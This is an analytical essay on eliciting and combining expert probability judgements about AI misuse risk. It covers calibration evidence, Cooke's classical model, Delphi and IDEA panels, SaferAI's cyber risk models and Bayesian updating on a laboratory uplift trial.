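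In a 2018 study of ice sheets, 20 specialists each answered 16 seed questions. *Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data* (Nane and Cooke, 2024) lists all 320 results. In at least 128 of them (40%), the true value fell outside the specialist's 90% range. One specialist missed at most two of the 16, while another missed at least 12. Other panels have done badly too. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) reviews 49 studies on subjects from food poisoning to volcanoes. A standard test would reject the probabilities given by about three-quarters of the 530 experts at the 5% level.

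A regulator who puts such ranges into a risk model will underestimate the chance of an extreme outcome. Expertise can make the problem worse. *Forecasts or fortune-telling* (Rae and Alexander, 2017), a review of research on expert estimates of accident risk, cites evidence that experts give narrower ranges than lay people on questions beyond their data but are no more accurate. Practice questions with feedback make experts less confident, which is an improvement for most of them.

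### Anchors and wording

People who have a number in mind tend to stay too close to it, which psychologists call anchoring. Rae and Alexander describe an expert who estimates the hourly risk of death in a car and then on a motorbike. The two estimates will probably be closer together than the real figures. An AI panel that sees the developer's own risk estimate first has the same problem. Organisers can reduce anchoring by collecting private estimates before they show anyone else's, and by asking for the lowest and highest plausible values before the best guess. But they shouldn't withhold measurements to avoid anchoring. The 6.6% success rate of novices without a model in the Active Site laboratory trial is an anchor, but it is also the best evidence about such novices.

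An uneven briefing can also mislead experts. If they read a lot about one cause of accidents and little about another, they tend to base their estimates mostly on the first, even though the missing detail should make them less certain. Someone who reads forty pages on a model's virology scores and one paragraph on buying laboratory equipment will probably give the equipment too little thought.

Large surveys of AI researchers show how much a question's wording affects the answers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports a survey of 2,778 researchers in late 2023. Some estimated when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and their combined forecast reached a 50% chance in 2047. Others estimated when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply, and their combined forecast reached 50% only in 2116. Occupations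 consist of tasks, so the second date should be no later than the first, but it was 69 years later.

In the same survey, the median researcher gave a 5% chance that advances in AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. Another group was asked about only one route to that outcome, people's inability to control advanced AI, and its median was 10%. The two medians are inconsistent, because one route can't be more likely than all the routes together. A regulator can easily check for this kind of inconsistency by giving two versions of a question to random halves of a panel.

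Rae and Alexander report that people differ widely in what they mean by phrases such as "medium likelihood", so two experts who choose the same phrase may disagree about the risk.

### Errors that experts share

Averaging several estimates helps when some are too high and others too low, because the errors partly cancel. If everyone errs in the same direction, the average is no better than a randomly chosen expert's estimate. On two of the 16 ice-sheet questions, all 20 specialists' middle estimates were too low. Nane and Cooke calculate that differences between questions explained 55% of the variation in that study's results, while differences between experts explained less than 2%.

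A simple formula shows how shared error affects a large panel. If the errors of every pair of experts have correlation ρ, then averaging n experts is only as good as averaging this many independent ones:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If experts' errors have a correlation of 0.2, a panel of 272 is about as informative as five independent experts, and adding thousands more would not raise that number above five. The 0.2 is invented, but AI specialists' errors probably are correlated, because they read the same papers and watch the same benchmarks, and most of the groups in the forecasting studies underestimated test scores. A police analyst, or a biologist who has taught beginners, may therefore add more to a panel than another twenty machine learning researchers.

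Averaging single best guesses also lets a few very high guesses pull the result up a long way. In a study for the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for salmonella. Their middle estimates averaged 533, but the true number was 200. When Cooke and colleagues pooled the experts' full distributions, the midpoint was close to 200. Cooke (2026), in *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, finds extreme errors so common that an average of best guesses may never settle on a stable value, however many experts contribute.

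### Who answers, and what they stand to gain

People who answer surveys about AI risk are not a random sample of people who know about AI. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports an MIT-led study of 272 experts. The researchers invited 826 people from their own database and on colleagues' recommendations, and 163 of them completed the survey. The other experts came through professional networks or a public form on which people could nominate themselves. Experts rated only the risks they claimed to know about. Saeri and colleagues accept that the recruitment and the choice of risks may both have attracted people who were more worried than their peers. Selection could just as easily favour people who are less worried, since a panel of engineers from AI companies would consist of people who had already decided that the work was safe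 enough to do.

Financial interests may affect estimates too. There seems to be no good measurement of this effect for AI risk, so the nearest evidence comes from medicine. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh and colleagues, 2017) reviewed studies of drugs and medical devices. Studies funded by manufacturers were 27% more likely than the rest to report favourable results, and 34% more likely to reach favourable conclusions. Because these studies had data and published methods, they left less room for bias than a probability that an expert gives without a calculation.

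AI specialists can have a financial interest in judging risk to be either low or high. A developer's employees may own shares that would lose value if a regulator blocked a release. A charity that works on catastrophic risk depends on donors who think the risk is large, and companies that audit AI systems gain from stricter rules. Even if these people are all honest, they may have spent years hearing mostly one side's arguments.

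### When expertise deserves special standing

People who know a subject well may still forecast it poorly. Rae and Alexander consider three advantages an expert might have: private information, an understanding of causes, and general skill at forecasting. They find little reason to think that private information helps with rare accidents, because there are too few past cases to learn from. Even insurance underwriters, tested on the kind of death rates they used at work, did only slightly better than lay people.

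Rae and Alexander conclude that expert judgement plausibly deserves special standing, but only for well-understood local causes. In their example, scientists have a clear advantage in predicting how a given rate of carbon dioxide emissions will affect global temperature, but no clear advantage in predicting how governments will respond to climate change.

For each step of a risk model, it is useful to check whether the experts' experience covers the question they are asked. Someone whose job is to break into computer systems to find their weaknesses can judge whether an attack written by a model will work on a particular server. A virologist can spot a fatal mistake in a laboratory plan. Neither has special insight into how many criminal groups will use a new model next year. The virologists who overestimated the novices in the Active Site trial knew the laboratory work well, but they may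 have known much less about how beginners cope without instructions.

A risk model needs a number even for the poorly understood steps, and rejecting the specialists' number does not produce a better one. This justifies using their estimates, with wide ranges, but not giving them more weight on those steps than a careful generalist's. Rae and Alexander add that when nobody will ever learn the true risk, an expert's probability is in practice an endorsement of a design and the process behind it. An AI researcher who puts the chance of disaster at one in a million may mostly be expressing confidence in the developer.

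Forecasting AI's effects is also hard to learn. People get better at forecasting by making many predictions and soon finding out whether they were right, as weather forecasters do every day. Someone who estimates in 2026 how much a model will help criminals may not get an answer until 2028, when hardly anyone uses that model and the lesson may no longer apply. Knowledge of what models can't do also goes out of date within months. A virologist's knowledge of viruses lasts for years, but they may be judging chatbots by the mistakes of a model that its developer has since replaced twice.

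### Delphi, IDEA and the Sheffield method

In the *Delphi method*, which researchers at RAND developed in the 1950s, experts learn from each other without meeting. Each expert answers a questionnaire alone and gives reasons, then answers again after seeing an anonymous summary of the group's responses. After two or three rounds, the organisers usually report the median or mean of the final answers.

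Anonymity stops a famous professor from swaying the others by rank, but people can still move towards the middle just because it is the middle, so a narrower spread in the last round may reflect conformity instead of better information. Dropout can also make a panel appear to agree more than it did, if dissenters are more likely to leave. In the study by Saeri and colleagues, 214 of the 272 experts completed all three rounds.

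*IDEA* stands for investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate. Experts first investigate the question alone and write down the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and how sure they are that the truth lies within that range. They then discuss the anonymous answers with a facilitator, who looks for evidence some of them missed and for different readings of the question. The facilitator doesn't try to get them to agree. Each expert then makes a second private estimate, and the organisers combine these mathematically, often with equal weights.

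In the *Sheffield method*, a small group works with a facilitator and a file of evidence to reach an agreed answer. Each member privately writes down plausible limits, a median and quartiles (the values that divide the possibilities into four equally likely parts). The facilitator displays these as curves and asks the members to explain their differences. The group then agrees on one curve. It need not match any member's own belief, because it represents what a rational, impartial observer would believe after hearing the whole discussion. The facilitator checks the curve by pointing out what it implies, such as a 10% chance that more than half of novices succeed.

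Discussion helps more when the right answer is also the most persuasive. Groups do well on riddles, Rae and Alexander explain, because everyone recognises the solution once somebody finds it. People can't recognise a correct risk estimate in the same way, so a confident person with a plausible mistake can win the argument. But discussion can also expose faulty reasoning and out-of-date facts, which is particularly valuable for AI, where one member may have tested a model last week and another last year. IDEA therefore looks like the best of the three for an AI regulator, because it allows that exchange and still keeps each person's final estimate separate.

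### Cooke's classical model

All three procedures can be run without checking whether an expert's probabilities are reliable. The mathematician Roger Cooke designed the *classical model* to check this and give more weight to the experts who pass. Experts answer the real questions along with some seed questions, most often ten. For each, they give 5%, 50% and 95% values, which divide the possible answers into four intervals. The true answer should fall into these intervals with probabilities p = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05).

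If N is the number of seed questions and s is the share of true answers that fell into each interval, the model calculates

T = 2N × the sum of s × ln(s / p) over the four intervals

An empty interval adds nothing to the sum. T is zero if the shares match the probabilities exactly, and it grows as they diverge. The *calibration score* is the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a T at least this large, so a score near 0 suggests poor calibration. It is calculated from a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom.

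The *information score* rewards narrow ranges. For each question, the analyst takes a scale that covers every expert's answers and the truth, with a margin at each end. If r is the fraction of that scale that an interval occupies, the score is

I = the sum of p × ln(p / r) over the four intervals

averaged over the questions. An expert's weight is the calibration score times the information score, or zero if the calibration score is below a chosen cut-off. The analyst then rescales the weights so that they add up to one. As Cooke, in *Classical Model Performance Measures and Combination*, explains, calibration scores vary so much more than information scores that they largely decide the weights. Narrow ranges mainly help to separate experts who are about equally well calibrated.

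Suppose three experts answer ten seed questions about AI test results, each on a scale from 0 to 100. On a typical question, expert A gives the values 20, 40 and 60, B gives 30, 40 and 50, and C gives 35, 40 and 45. A's values divide the scale into four intervals, which occupy 20%, 20%, 20% and 40% of it, so A's information score is 0.05 ln(0.05/0.2) + 0.9 ln(0.45/0.2) + 0.05 ln(0.05/0.4) = 0.56. To keep the example simple, each expert's information score is the same on every question.

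| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| True answers in each of the four intervals | 1, 5, 4, 0 | 2, 4, 3, 1 | 3, 2, 2, 3 |
| T | 1.50 | 3.56 | 15.01 |
| Calibration score | 0.68 | 0.31 | 0.002 |
| Information score | 0.56 | 1.15 | 1.76 |
| Product | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.003 |
| Weight with a cut-off of 0.05 | 51% | 49% | 0% |

After ten test questions, experts A, B and C are asked whether more than half of novices would complete a laboratory task with a new model. If A puts the chance at 30%, B at 50% and C at 90%, equal weights give 57% and the classical model gives about 40%. The classical model gives C little weight because six of the ten true answers to the test questions fell outside C's narrow ranges.

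The example also shows how much an expert's score and weight depend on luck. If one of the two answers that fell below B's 5% value had been slightly higher, B's calibration score would have been 0.71 and B's weight 68%. Nane and Cooke accept that the chi-squared approximation is not very good for small numbers of seed questions, and that it can detect only large differences between experts.

Analysts normally choose the cut-off that gives the combined forecast its best score on the seed questions. This often leaves one or two people with nearly all the weight. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, recalculated a study of political violence in which one of 15 experts received 98.2% of the weight. That expert scored best on the panel, but all 15 were poorly calibrated, with calibration scores below 0.001.

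### Do performance weights beat equal weights?

Early tests of the model used Cooke's own scores and the same seed questions that had set the weights. In these tests, performance weights beat equal weights in 44 of 45 studies. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) objects that such a test may automatically favour Cooke's method and can't show how well the weights work on new questions.

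Cross-validation deals with the second objection. Cooke and colleagues set the weights on about 80% of the seed questions, tested them on the rest, and repeated this for every possible split (45 splits for ten questions). Performance weights did better in 42 of 49 studies, with a combined score typically 1.63 times as high.

The advantage of performance weights over equal weights came from narrower ranges. On the held-back questions, performance weights had an average calibration score of 0.43 and equal weights 0.54. Cooke and colleagues consider this a modest loss, because a perfectly calibrated source would average 0.5. But two or three held-back questions can hardly reveal poor calibration, so a regulator worried about extreme outcomes should be cautious about the narrower ranges.

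A simpler way to measure error, which doesn't depend on Cooke's scores, is distance from the truth. Pooling the experts' full distributions with equal weights cut the typical error by a factor of 1.46 compared with averaging their middle estimates. Weighting the experts by performance raised the factor to 1.65. Most of the improvement therefore came from asking for ranges and pooling them, which any regulator can do without seed questions.

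Performance weights make sense only if some experts are reliably better than others. To test this, Cooke and colleagues shuffled the answers within each panel 1,000 times, creating imaginary experts who differed only by chance. In 20 of the 49 studies, the real panel's average calibration score was higher than in 95% of the shuffled versions. Chance alone would produce two or three such studies. Most panels contain real differences in skill, though perhaps a fifth do not.

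Researchers have long disputed whether skill on seed questions carries over to the real ones. Bolger and Rowe (2015), in *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment*, criticised performance weights. As Rae and Alexander summarise the argument, seed questions mostly test skill with probabilities, so a well-calibrated expert who knows little can outweigh a better-informed colleague. Cooke (2015) replied under the same title that this evaluation did not use the extensive public data on experts' performance. Cooke also argued that the weights are meant to reward calibration, and that there is no reason to think calibration fails to carry over. Williams, Wilson and Wilson (2020), in *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF*, repeat another of Bolger and Rowe's points, that the weights are themselves uncertain and equal weighting avoids that uncertainty.

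The ice-sheet study supports this last point. Across the different choices of held-back questions, eight of the 20 experts received some weight at least once, and for seven of those eight it ranged from zero to all of the weight. Cooke and colleagues accept that cross-validation supports the method in general but not any particular set of weights.

Calleo's simulations suggest a compromise in which experts are weighted by performance without a cut-off, so that every expert keeps some weight. Forecast errors were then 13% to 19% lower than with equal weights, while performance weights with the optimised cut-off gained little or nothing over equal weights on new questions. An agency could publish results from both the milder weighting and equal weights. If the two lead to different decisions, it should look at which experts cause the difference before relying on either. Much of the evidence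 for performance weights comes from Cooke and collaborators, who have a stake in the method, though they have made their data public.

### Seed questions about AI

Good seed questions are harder to find for AI than for ice sheets, partly because AI results have common causes. If all ten questions are about benchmark scores in 2025, someone who expected rapid progress that year could do well on all of them for that reason alone. Calleo studied three panels whose seed questions covered similar quantities in different regions and periods, and estimated that their 18 to 21 questions provided only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. If every pair of questions has a correlation of at least 0.25, adding more questions can never provide more information than about 15 independent ones would.

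Even accurate scores on last year's models may not show which experts are right about next year's. If progress slowed in 2027, the experts who scored best on questions about 2025 could be the most likely to be wrong. The 2022 tournament adds to this doubt, because short-term accuracy there was almost unrelated to views on long-term risks.

The experts must also not know the answers to the seed questions, which is hard to arrange because developers publish test scores as soon as they release a model. A question about those scores may only show who has read the announcement. Unpublished results would work better. For example, in the six months before the Active Site trial's results were published, they would have made excellent seed questions about help for novices. A regulator that can demand developers' internal test results could use them to write new seed questions for every panel.

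The seed questions should also match the step that the expert has to estimate. Questions about past fraud figures may help identify who understands criminals' use of AI, but not who understands virus work. No suitable seed questions exist for the chance of an unprecedented catastrophe, so weighting the experts equally is more defensible there.

### What the 272 experts agreed on

In September 2025, Saeri and colleagues surveyed 272 experts in a Delphi study. For each risk they knew about, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely each level was in the period to 2030. In October and November, they saw the group's answers and reasons and could revise their own. Experts gave dangerous AI capabilities the highest average chance of catastrophe, at 21.5% (95% interval 16.9% to 26.4%).

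That interval measures how much the average might change with a different sample of similar experts. It doesn't account for errors the experts all share, so it is not a range for the true risk.

The study's best-known finding, that 18 of 24 risks have more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, is based on averages of estimates that differed sharply, so it is not a consensus. If eight experts say 2% and two say 60%, the average is 13.6%, although most of them think the risk is far below 10%. Saeri and colleagues set a strict rule for agreement about which groups were vulnerable and which were responsible, but not about the probabilities of harm. The rule required at least 90% of answers to lie within one point of the median on a five-point scale, with more than 60% exactly on it.

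Saeri and colleagues state in a footnote that the figures summarise beliefs and are not calibrated frequencies. But the headline on the study's website, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, is that 18 of the 24 risk areas "carry" at least a 10% probability of catastrophic outcomes. A regulator who read only the website could easily mistake a survey average for a measured risk.

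The experts may also have had different events in mind, since a financial loss of more than $100 billion counted as a catastrophe, as did a million deaths. At the 2025 rate, cybercrime losses reported to the FBI would come to about $105 billion over five years. AI causes only part of that, but an expert who added up five years of ordinary fraud could reach the threshold without imagining a disaster. The answer format may also have raised the figures, because people who divide points among five boxes tend to put a few in each. That might help explain why no risk was put below 5%, even on the assumption that governments and companies took sensible precautions.

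The study is still useful for deciding which risks to examine first. It can't show whether a particular model materially increases any of them, because nobody asked the experts to compare the world with and without that model. The closest comparison was between business as usual and "pragmatic" precautions, under which the estimate for dangerous capabilities fell to 12%. Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept the description of those precautions brief, and acknowledge that different experts may have imagined different policies.

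The panel did agree that developers of general-purpose AI and governments bear most of the responsibility for dealing with the risks. Saeri and colleagues say that disagreement about responsibility is largely about values and that more data would not resolve it. The panel's agreement must then also rest partly on values, and the experts have no special standing on those.

### Choosing a panel and recording dissent

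The Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the Delphi study and reviewed its design, but Saeri and colleagues say the bank did not influence the results. Two of the paper's authors are from the bank, several are from companies that sell AI governance services, and many also sat on the panel. The core research team declares no competing interests, but acknowledges that some panel members may have had them and argues that anonymous answers limited the effect. Anonymity protects people from pressure by an employer, but it also prevents readers from checking whether panel members with a stake in the result answered differently.

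A regulator could check whether panel members' interests affect their combined estimate while keeping their names confidential. Each member would declare jobs, shares, grants and strong public positions on the question. The regulator would then publish the estimate twice, with and without the members who have a direct stake. If the two figures are close, a developer or campaign group will find it difficult to dismiss the panel as biased. Whoever makes the decision needs to know if the figures differ a lot.

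A panel that excludes everyone with a stake in the outcome, as the European Union's scientific panel does with AI providers' staff, loses what some of them know about unpublished tests and failures. A sensible arrangement is to let a developer's staff present evidence and answer questions, then leave before the panel makes its estimates.

It makes more sense to choose the other members for their knowledge of particular steps of the risk model than for their fame. Cooke writes in the magazine Resources that forecasting skill is not associated with citations or status. Testers could estimate what the AI can do, teachers of laboratory skills could estimate how much it helps beginners, and crime analysts could estimate how many people will try to cause harm. A few generalists with good forecasting records could estimate every step for comparison.

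Even a well-chosen panel may split. If six members put the chance of a disaster at 0.1% and six put it at 20%, the average is about 10%, which no member believes. The two groups probably disagree about one step, and the regulator may be able to order a test of it. Reporting only the average, or an agreed statement that the risk is "moderate", hides that opportunity. The regulator should keep each member's estimates from before and after the discussion, along with their reasons and the evidence that would change their mind. It should also score those estimates whenever a trial or an incident makes that possible, so that the experts get some of the feedback that is rare in their field.

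## How can measurements and judgements be combined in one estimate?

Even with a good expert panel, a regulator still has to combine the panel's probabilities with test scores. One way is to use a risk model, in which measurements supply the estimates for some of the steps between an attempt and the damage, and experts supply the rest. Another is Bayesian updating, which uses a measurement to revise an existing belief. A regulator can also ask experts before a trial what they would conclude from each possible result, and compare their answers with what they conclude afterwards.

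### From a test score to a probability

Much of the published work on risk models for AI comes from SaferAI, a research organisation. A pilot study, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), tried to turn a test score into the chance that a single step of a cyberattack succeeds. In its scenario, a criminal group tricks staff at a large American company with tailored emails, installs malware on the company's network and then steals data or money. Experts estimated only the chance that the group would succeed in creating and deploying the malware. Forecasters in another study had put this chance at 25% for a group without a language model.

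The test was Cybench, a set of tasks from hacking competitions. The organisers recorded how long the fastest human team took on each task, which gives a rough measure of difficulty. Murray and colleagues picked five tasks, with times ranging from seven minutes to five and a half hours. For each one, the experts assumed it was the hardest task a model could reliably solve, and estimated the chance that a group using that model would succeed.

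The experts put the chance at 30% to 35% with the models available at the time, and at 40% to 65% with a model that could solve even the hardest tasks. If nothing else in the attack changes, the total risk rises in proportion to the chance at this step, so it would be 1.2 to 1.4 times the baseline in the first case and 1.6 to 2.6 times in the second. A regulator who considers a doubling of risk material would set the threshold at 50%, which falls within the experts' second range.

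The experts had worked in two groups, and most of the spread in their estimates was between the groups. For a task that took the fastest team 42 minutes, the final estimates ran from 35% to 45% in one group and from 27% to 28% in the other. The group with the higher estimates argued that many criminals have limited technical skills, so a model that solves hard problems would help them a lot. The other group argued that competition tasks are tidy and isolated, while real malware involves many connected problems, and that few criminals know how to use a model effectively.

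Only seven of the 20 experts invited answered every question, and Murray and colleagues excluded two experts who had misread a question. Participants had about 15 minutes for each task, including discussion. One expert's estimate for the easiest task fell from 75% in the first round to 30% in the second. A probability based on these answers is weakly supported, but the study did show where the experts disagreed. Murray and colleagues recognise that more hacking puzzles would not settle the disagreement. A trial of how much a model helps people write working malware might settle it.

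The best Cybench score reached 82% by the end of 2025, so the upper end of the pilot's mapping, which was meant for hypothetical models, soon came close to describing real ones.

### From one step to a yearly loss

In December 2025 SaferAI extended the approach to whole attacks. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* contains nine scenarios, from an amateur redirecting a company's invoices to espionage by a leading state. One is about ransomware, in which criminals steal and encrypt a firm's files and demand payment. The baseline for attacks on small and medium-sized firms, without AI, is a simple product:

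10 groups × 200 attacks a year × 6.4% success × $0.8 million = about $102 million a year

The 6.4% is the product of estimates for steps such as getting into the network, gaining an administrator's powers and encrypting the files. The $0.8 million consists of about $650,000 for recovery, from an industry survey, and $165,000 for the ransom, assuming that 30% of victims pay an average of $550,000. Another survey suggests that at least 56% pay. Using that figure would raise the damage per attack by about 18%, so even the part of the model with the most data depends on which source someone chooses.

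SaferAI tested whether expert review would catch bad inputs by altering three of the 12 probabilities in one baseline, along with the reasons given for them, and sending the baseline to a reviewer. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* reports that the reviewer objected to all three. The test involved only one reviewer and one model, but it needs few resources and a regulator could copy it.

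To account for AI, SaferAI then chose about five tasks of increasing difficulty from a benchmark and treated each as a level of capability. A model is at a given level if it solves that level's task more than nine times out of ten and usually fails at harder ones. Using the IDEA procedure, the experts estimate every factor in the risk model at every level. The ransomware scenario has ten factors to estimate, so with five levels each expert gives 50 best guesses and ranges in each of the two rounds. SaferAI reduces the work somewhat by leaving out steps at which criminals already succeed at least 85% of the time, since AI can add little there.

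A computer simulation combines the answers. It picks an expert at random, draws a value for each factor from that expert's range, calculates the yearly loss, and repeats these steps many thousands of times. All the values in each round come from the same expert because someone who thinks AI will attract many more criminals may also think it will make each attack more successful. Mixing one expert's high figures with another's low ones would make extreme outcomes look rarer than either expert believes.

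The ranges affect the result as well as the best guesses. For quantities with no natural upper limit, such as the number of criminal groups, SaferAI uses a distribution with this average:

(lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

If the most likely number of groups is 10 and the limits are 5 and 60, the average is 17.5. If the upper limit is 20 instead, the average falls to 10.8, although the most likely number is still 10.

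### How far apart the answers were

SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. They estimated only the ransomware scenario for smaller firms, and this work took eight weeks and cost about $10,000. The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers and the damage, than about probabilities, and their disagreement about quantities grew as the hypothetical model became more capable. When SaferAI combined their answers, the average loss was higher than at least three-quarters of the simulated losses, so a few very large losses accounted for much of the expected harm.

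Some answers suggest that the task was too demanding. One expert's figure for AI-assisted attackers was a third of the baseline the expert had been shown, and another expert gave the same answer at all five levels for one factor.

For the other eight scenarios, SaferAI had the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five cybersecurity specialists. On the ransomware scenario, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average. But their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower, and in places the human estimate of the increase in total risk was more than ten times the simulated one. The simulated estimates are hard to classify because they are neither measurements nor the beliefs of any specialist, though a human expert did check them for implausible values.

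The simulated experts' results for ransomware against smaller firms were:

| AI available to attackers | Low estimate (5th percentile) | Most likely yearly loss | High estimate (95th percentile) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best models of late 2025 | $9 million | $103 million | $1.7 billion |
| A model that solves the hardest level | $30 million | $196 million | $2.9 billion |

The most likely loss nearly doubles, but the two ranges overlap almost completely. The extra capability could still make a difference despite this overlap, because much of the uncertainty, such as how many groups exist, applies to both rows. A regulator who wants to know the effect of the change should look at the ratio between the rows within each simulated draw.

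According to the simulations, the best AI of late 2025 raised the risk in seven of the nine scenarios and reduced it in the other two (espionage, and ransomware against large firms). The reductions are partly an artefact, because the simulated experts often gave narrower ranges than the baseline had, with less room for very high values. As in the example of the criminal groups, this can cut the average by more than a third even if no one expects the typical attacker to do worse. This is a good reason to follow SaferAI's advice against using the exact figures for decisions.

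### Updating a belief with a trial result

A trial can supply a number for one step of a risk model, but the experts usually have a view of that step already. Bayes' rule gives the amount by which the result should change it:

odds after the result = odds before the result × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the chance of getting a result if one hypothesis is true, divided by the chance of getting it if another is true. If two hypotheses start out equally likely and the result is four times as probable under the first, the odds become 4 to 1 in favour of the first, which is a probability of 80%.

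In the Active Site trial, five of the 76 novices with only the internet completed the three core laboratory tasks, compared with four of the 77 who also had language models. Suppose the success rate without models is known to be exactly 6.6%, as in the trial. If the success rate with models is p, the chance of four successes among 77 people is proportional to

p⁴ × (1 − p)⁷³

With 6.6% for no effect, 13.2% for a doubling and 19.7% for a tripling, "no effect" fits the result about 13 times better than a doubling and about 800 times better than a tripling.

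This result assumes that the baseline is exactly 6.6%, which is why it seems to contradict the trial's low power (it had only a 39% chance of detecting a doubling). The 6.6% comes from just five successes in the group without models, and the true rate could easily be anywhere from 3% to 15%. A doubling fits the data best if the true rates are 3.9% without models and 7.8% with them. We would then expect about three successes without models and six with them, so the observed five and four would not be very surprising. If we use the best-fitting baseline for each hypothesis, "no effect" fits the data only 2.6 times better than a doubling and about seven times better than a tripling.

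How much this matters depends on what the regulator believed beforehand. The forecasters had expected models to roughly double the success rate, so suppose a regulator started with similar views:

| Effect of the models | Belief before the trial | After, with the baseline fixed at 6.6% | After, with the most favourable baseline for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 84% | 46% |
| Doubling | 50% | 16% | 44% |
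| Tripling | 30% | 0.2% | 10% |

The regulator would be fairly sure that the models had no effect if the baseline were fixed, but when the baseline is uncertain, no effect and a doubling are about equally likely. The last column is designed to favour the larger effects by using the best baseline for each hypothesis. A full Bayesian calculation would instead average over the possible baselines, but someone would have to judge how plausible each one was.

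The result also depends on the starting beliefs. A more sceptical regulator who began with 60% on no effect, 30% on a doubling and 10% on a tripling would end with 82% on no effect in the last column, compared with the first regulator's 46%, even though both saw the same trial and applied the rule correctly. A larger trial would bring them closer together, as would more data on novices without models, which would reduce uncertainty about the baseline.

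### Newer models and more skilled people

The calculation is about novices using models from mid-2025, while a regulator in December 2026 would be deciding about a later model. One way to allow for the difference is to count the trial's result as only partly relevant. Statisticians do this by raising the likelihood ratio to a power between 0 and 1, where 1 means the trial is fully relevant and 0 means it is irrelevant.

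With a power of one half, the 2.6 becomes 1.6 and the 7 becomes 2.7. The first regulator would then assign probabilities of 32% to no effect, 50% to a doubling and 18% to a tripling, close to their starting estimate. The choice of one half is pure judgement. Someone who thinks newer models have overcome the main problems in the trial would choose a lower power, and someone who thinks the obstacle was novices' lack of manual skill would choose a higher one.

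Forecasters can also estimate the newer result directly. After participants in the study by Parry and colleagues learned how the trial ended, they predicted the success rate for people with models if it were repeated. Their median prediction was 7% for a repeat in 2026 and 11% for one in 2030. The middle half of the answers for 2026 ran from 6% to 7.5%. The forecasters agreed closely even though nobody had yet tested those models in a laboratory, and the 5.2% they had just seen may explain much of that agreement. Models from 2026 give better advice on these tasks than earlier models did, which is a reason to expect a higher figure.

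Applying the result to skilled people is harder, because the same measure may not suit them. If a trained biologist already has a 60% chance of completing a task, no model can double that chance, since even reaching 100% would be only a 1.67-fold increase. The model might still save the biologist months of work or let them attempt something harder, but a success rate on the novices' tasks would not show either benefit. The regulator has to choose a measure that makes sense for experts before judging how much of the novices' result applies to them.

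### Saying in advance what a result would mean

People who have seen a result can find a reason why it supports what they already thought. Conditional forecasts make this harder if experts give them before the trial. Parry and colleagues asked their forecasters to imagine a repeat of the trial in 2026 with newer models, and to estimate how likely a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 would be given each of several possible results.

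| Success rate with models in the imagined trial | Median chance of a large outbreak in 2028 |
|---|---|
| 5% (no large uplift) | 0.3% |
| 25% (five times the rate without models) | 0.7% |
| 50% | 1.3% |

A fivefold uplift therefore slightly more than doubled the estimated risk. This makes sense if novices account for only part of the risk, because the definition of an outbreak also covered laboratory accidents and attacks by trained people. Suppose a third of the 0.3% rises in proportion to novices' success and the rest stays fixed. Multiplying that third by five gives a total of 0.7%, and by ten gives 1.2%, close to the forecasters' answers. The forecasters may not have reasoned this way, and they may have disagreed more than their medians show. But a regulator could ask a panel whether a third is about right, which is easier to argue about than the chance of an outbreak.

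A regulator can also use the curve to set a trigger that everyone, including the developer, would know before the trial began. If the regulator would tighten safeguards at an estimated risk of 0.5%, a straight line between the first two points puts the trigger at a success rate of 15%. The trial would have to be large enough to estimate the success rate precisely, however. With 77 people and a true rate of 15%, chance alone could produce a result anywhere from about 7% to 23%.

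The forecasters' responses to the real trial show the problem with relying on reactions alone. The success rate with models was about a fifth of what the median forecaster had predicted. Of the 65 people who answered a second survey three months after the first, 26 lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 did not change it and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The 30 may have had good reasons, such as thinking that novices hardly matter, or they may just have been reluctant to change their minds. If each of them had written down a curve for that trial beforehand, anyone could check which explanation was right.

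The same method works for hacking. GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI Enabled Computer Worms* describes a 2025 pilot survey in which cybersecurity experts and forecasters estimated the damage from worms, which are programs that spread by themselves. When they assumed that AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled attackers to write elite-level exploits (programs that use software flaws), their median probability of a worm causing at least $10 billion of damage in 2026 roughly tripled, and their median estimate of total yearly damage from worms rose two- to fivefold.

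The condition in that survey is useful because a trial could test it, at least roughly. Organisers could recruit moderately skilled hackers, give some of them the model and count how many produced a working exploit of the required quality. If the condition were "AI becomes much better at hacking", the experts and the regulator could later disagree about whether it had happened.

### When a single probability is not credible

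When experts know so little that any single number would be misleading, a regulator can use a range instead, and this is often enough. In the invented example of the 50 criminal groups, the threshold was an extra $30 million of damage a year. With the new model, each group causes $0.8 million a year, so the total exceeds the threshold if the number of groups rises from 50 to 69. The experts don't have to agree on how many groups there will be. The model passes if their range is 50 to 60 and fails if it is 80 to 200. The regulator can't decide only if the range includes 69, such as 60 to 120, and then knows that the number of groups is worth investigating.

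Ranges still leave out why the experts are uncertain. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a CSET brief (Lohn, 2026), explains this with a die on which you have seen only three of the six sides, one with a star and two blank. Based on those three sides, you might put the probability of rolling a star at one in three. But you know only that at least one of the six sides has a star and that, since two are blank, at most four do.

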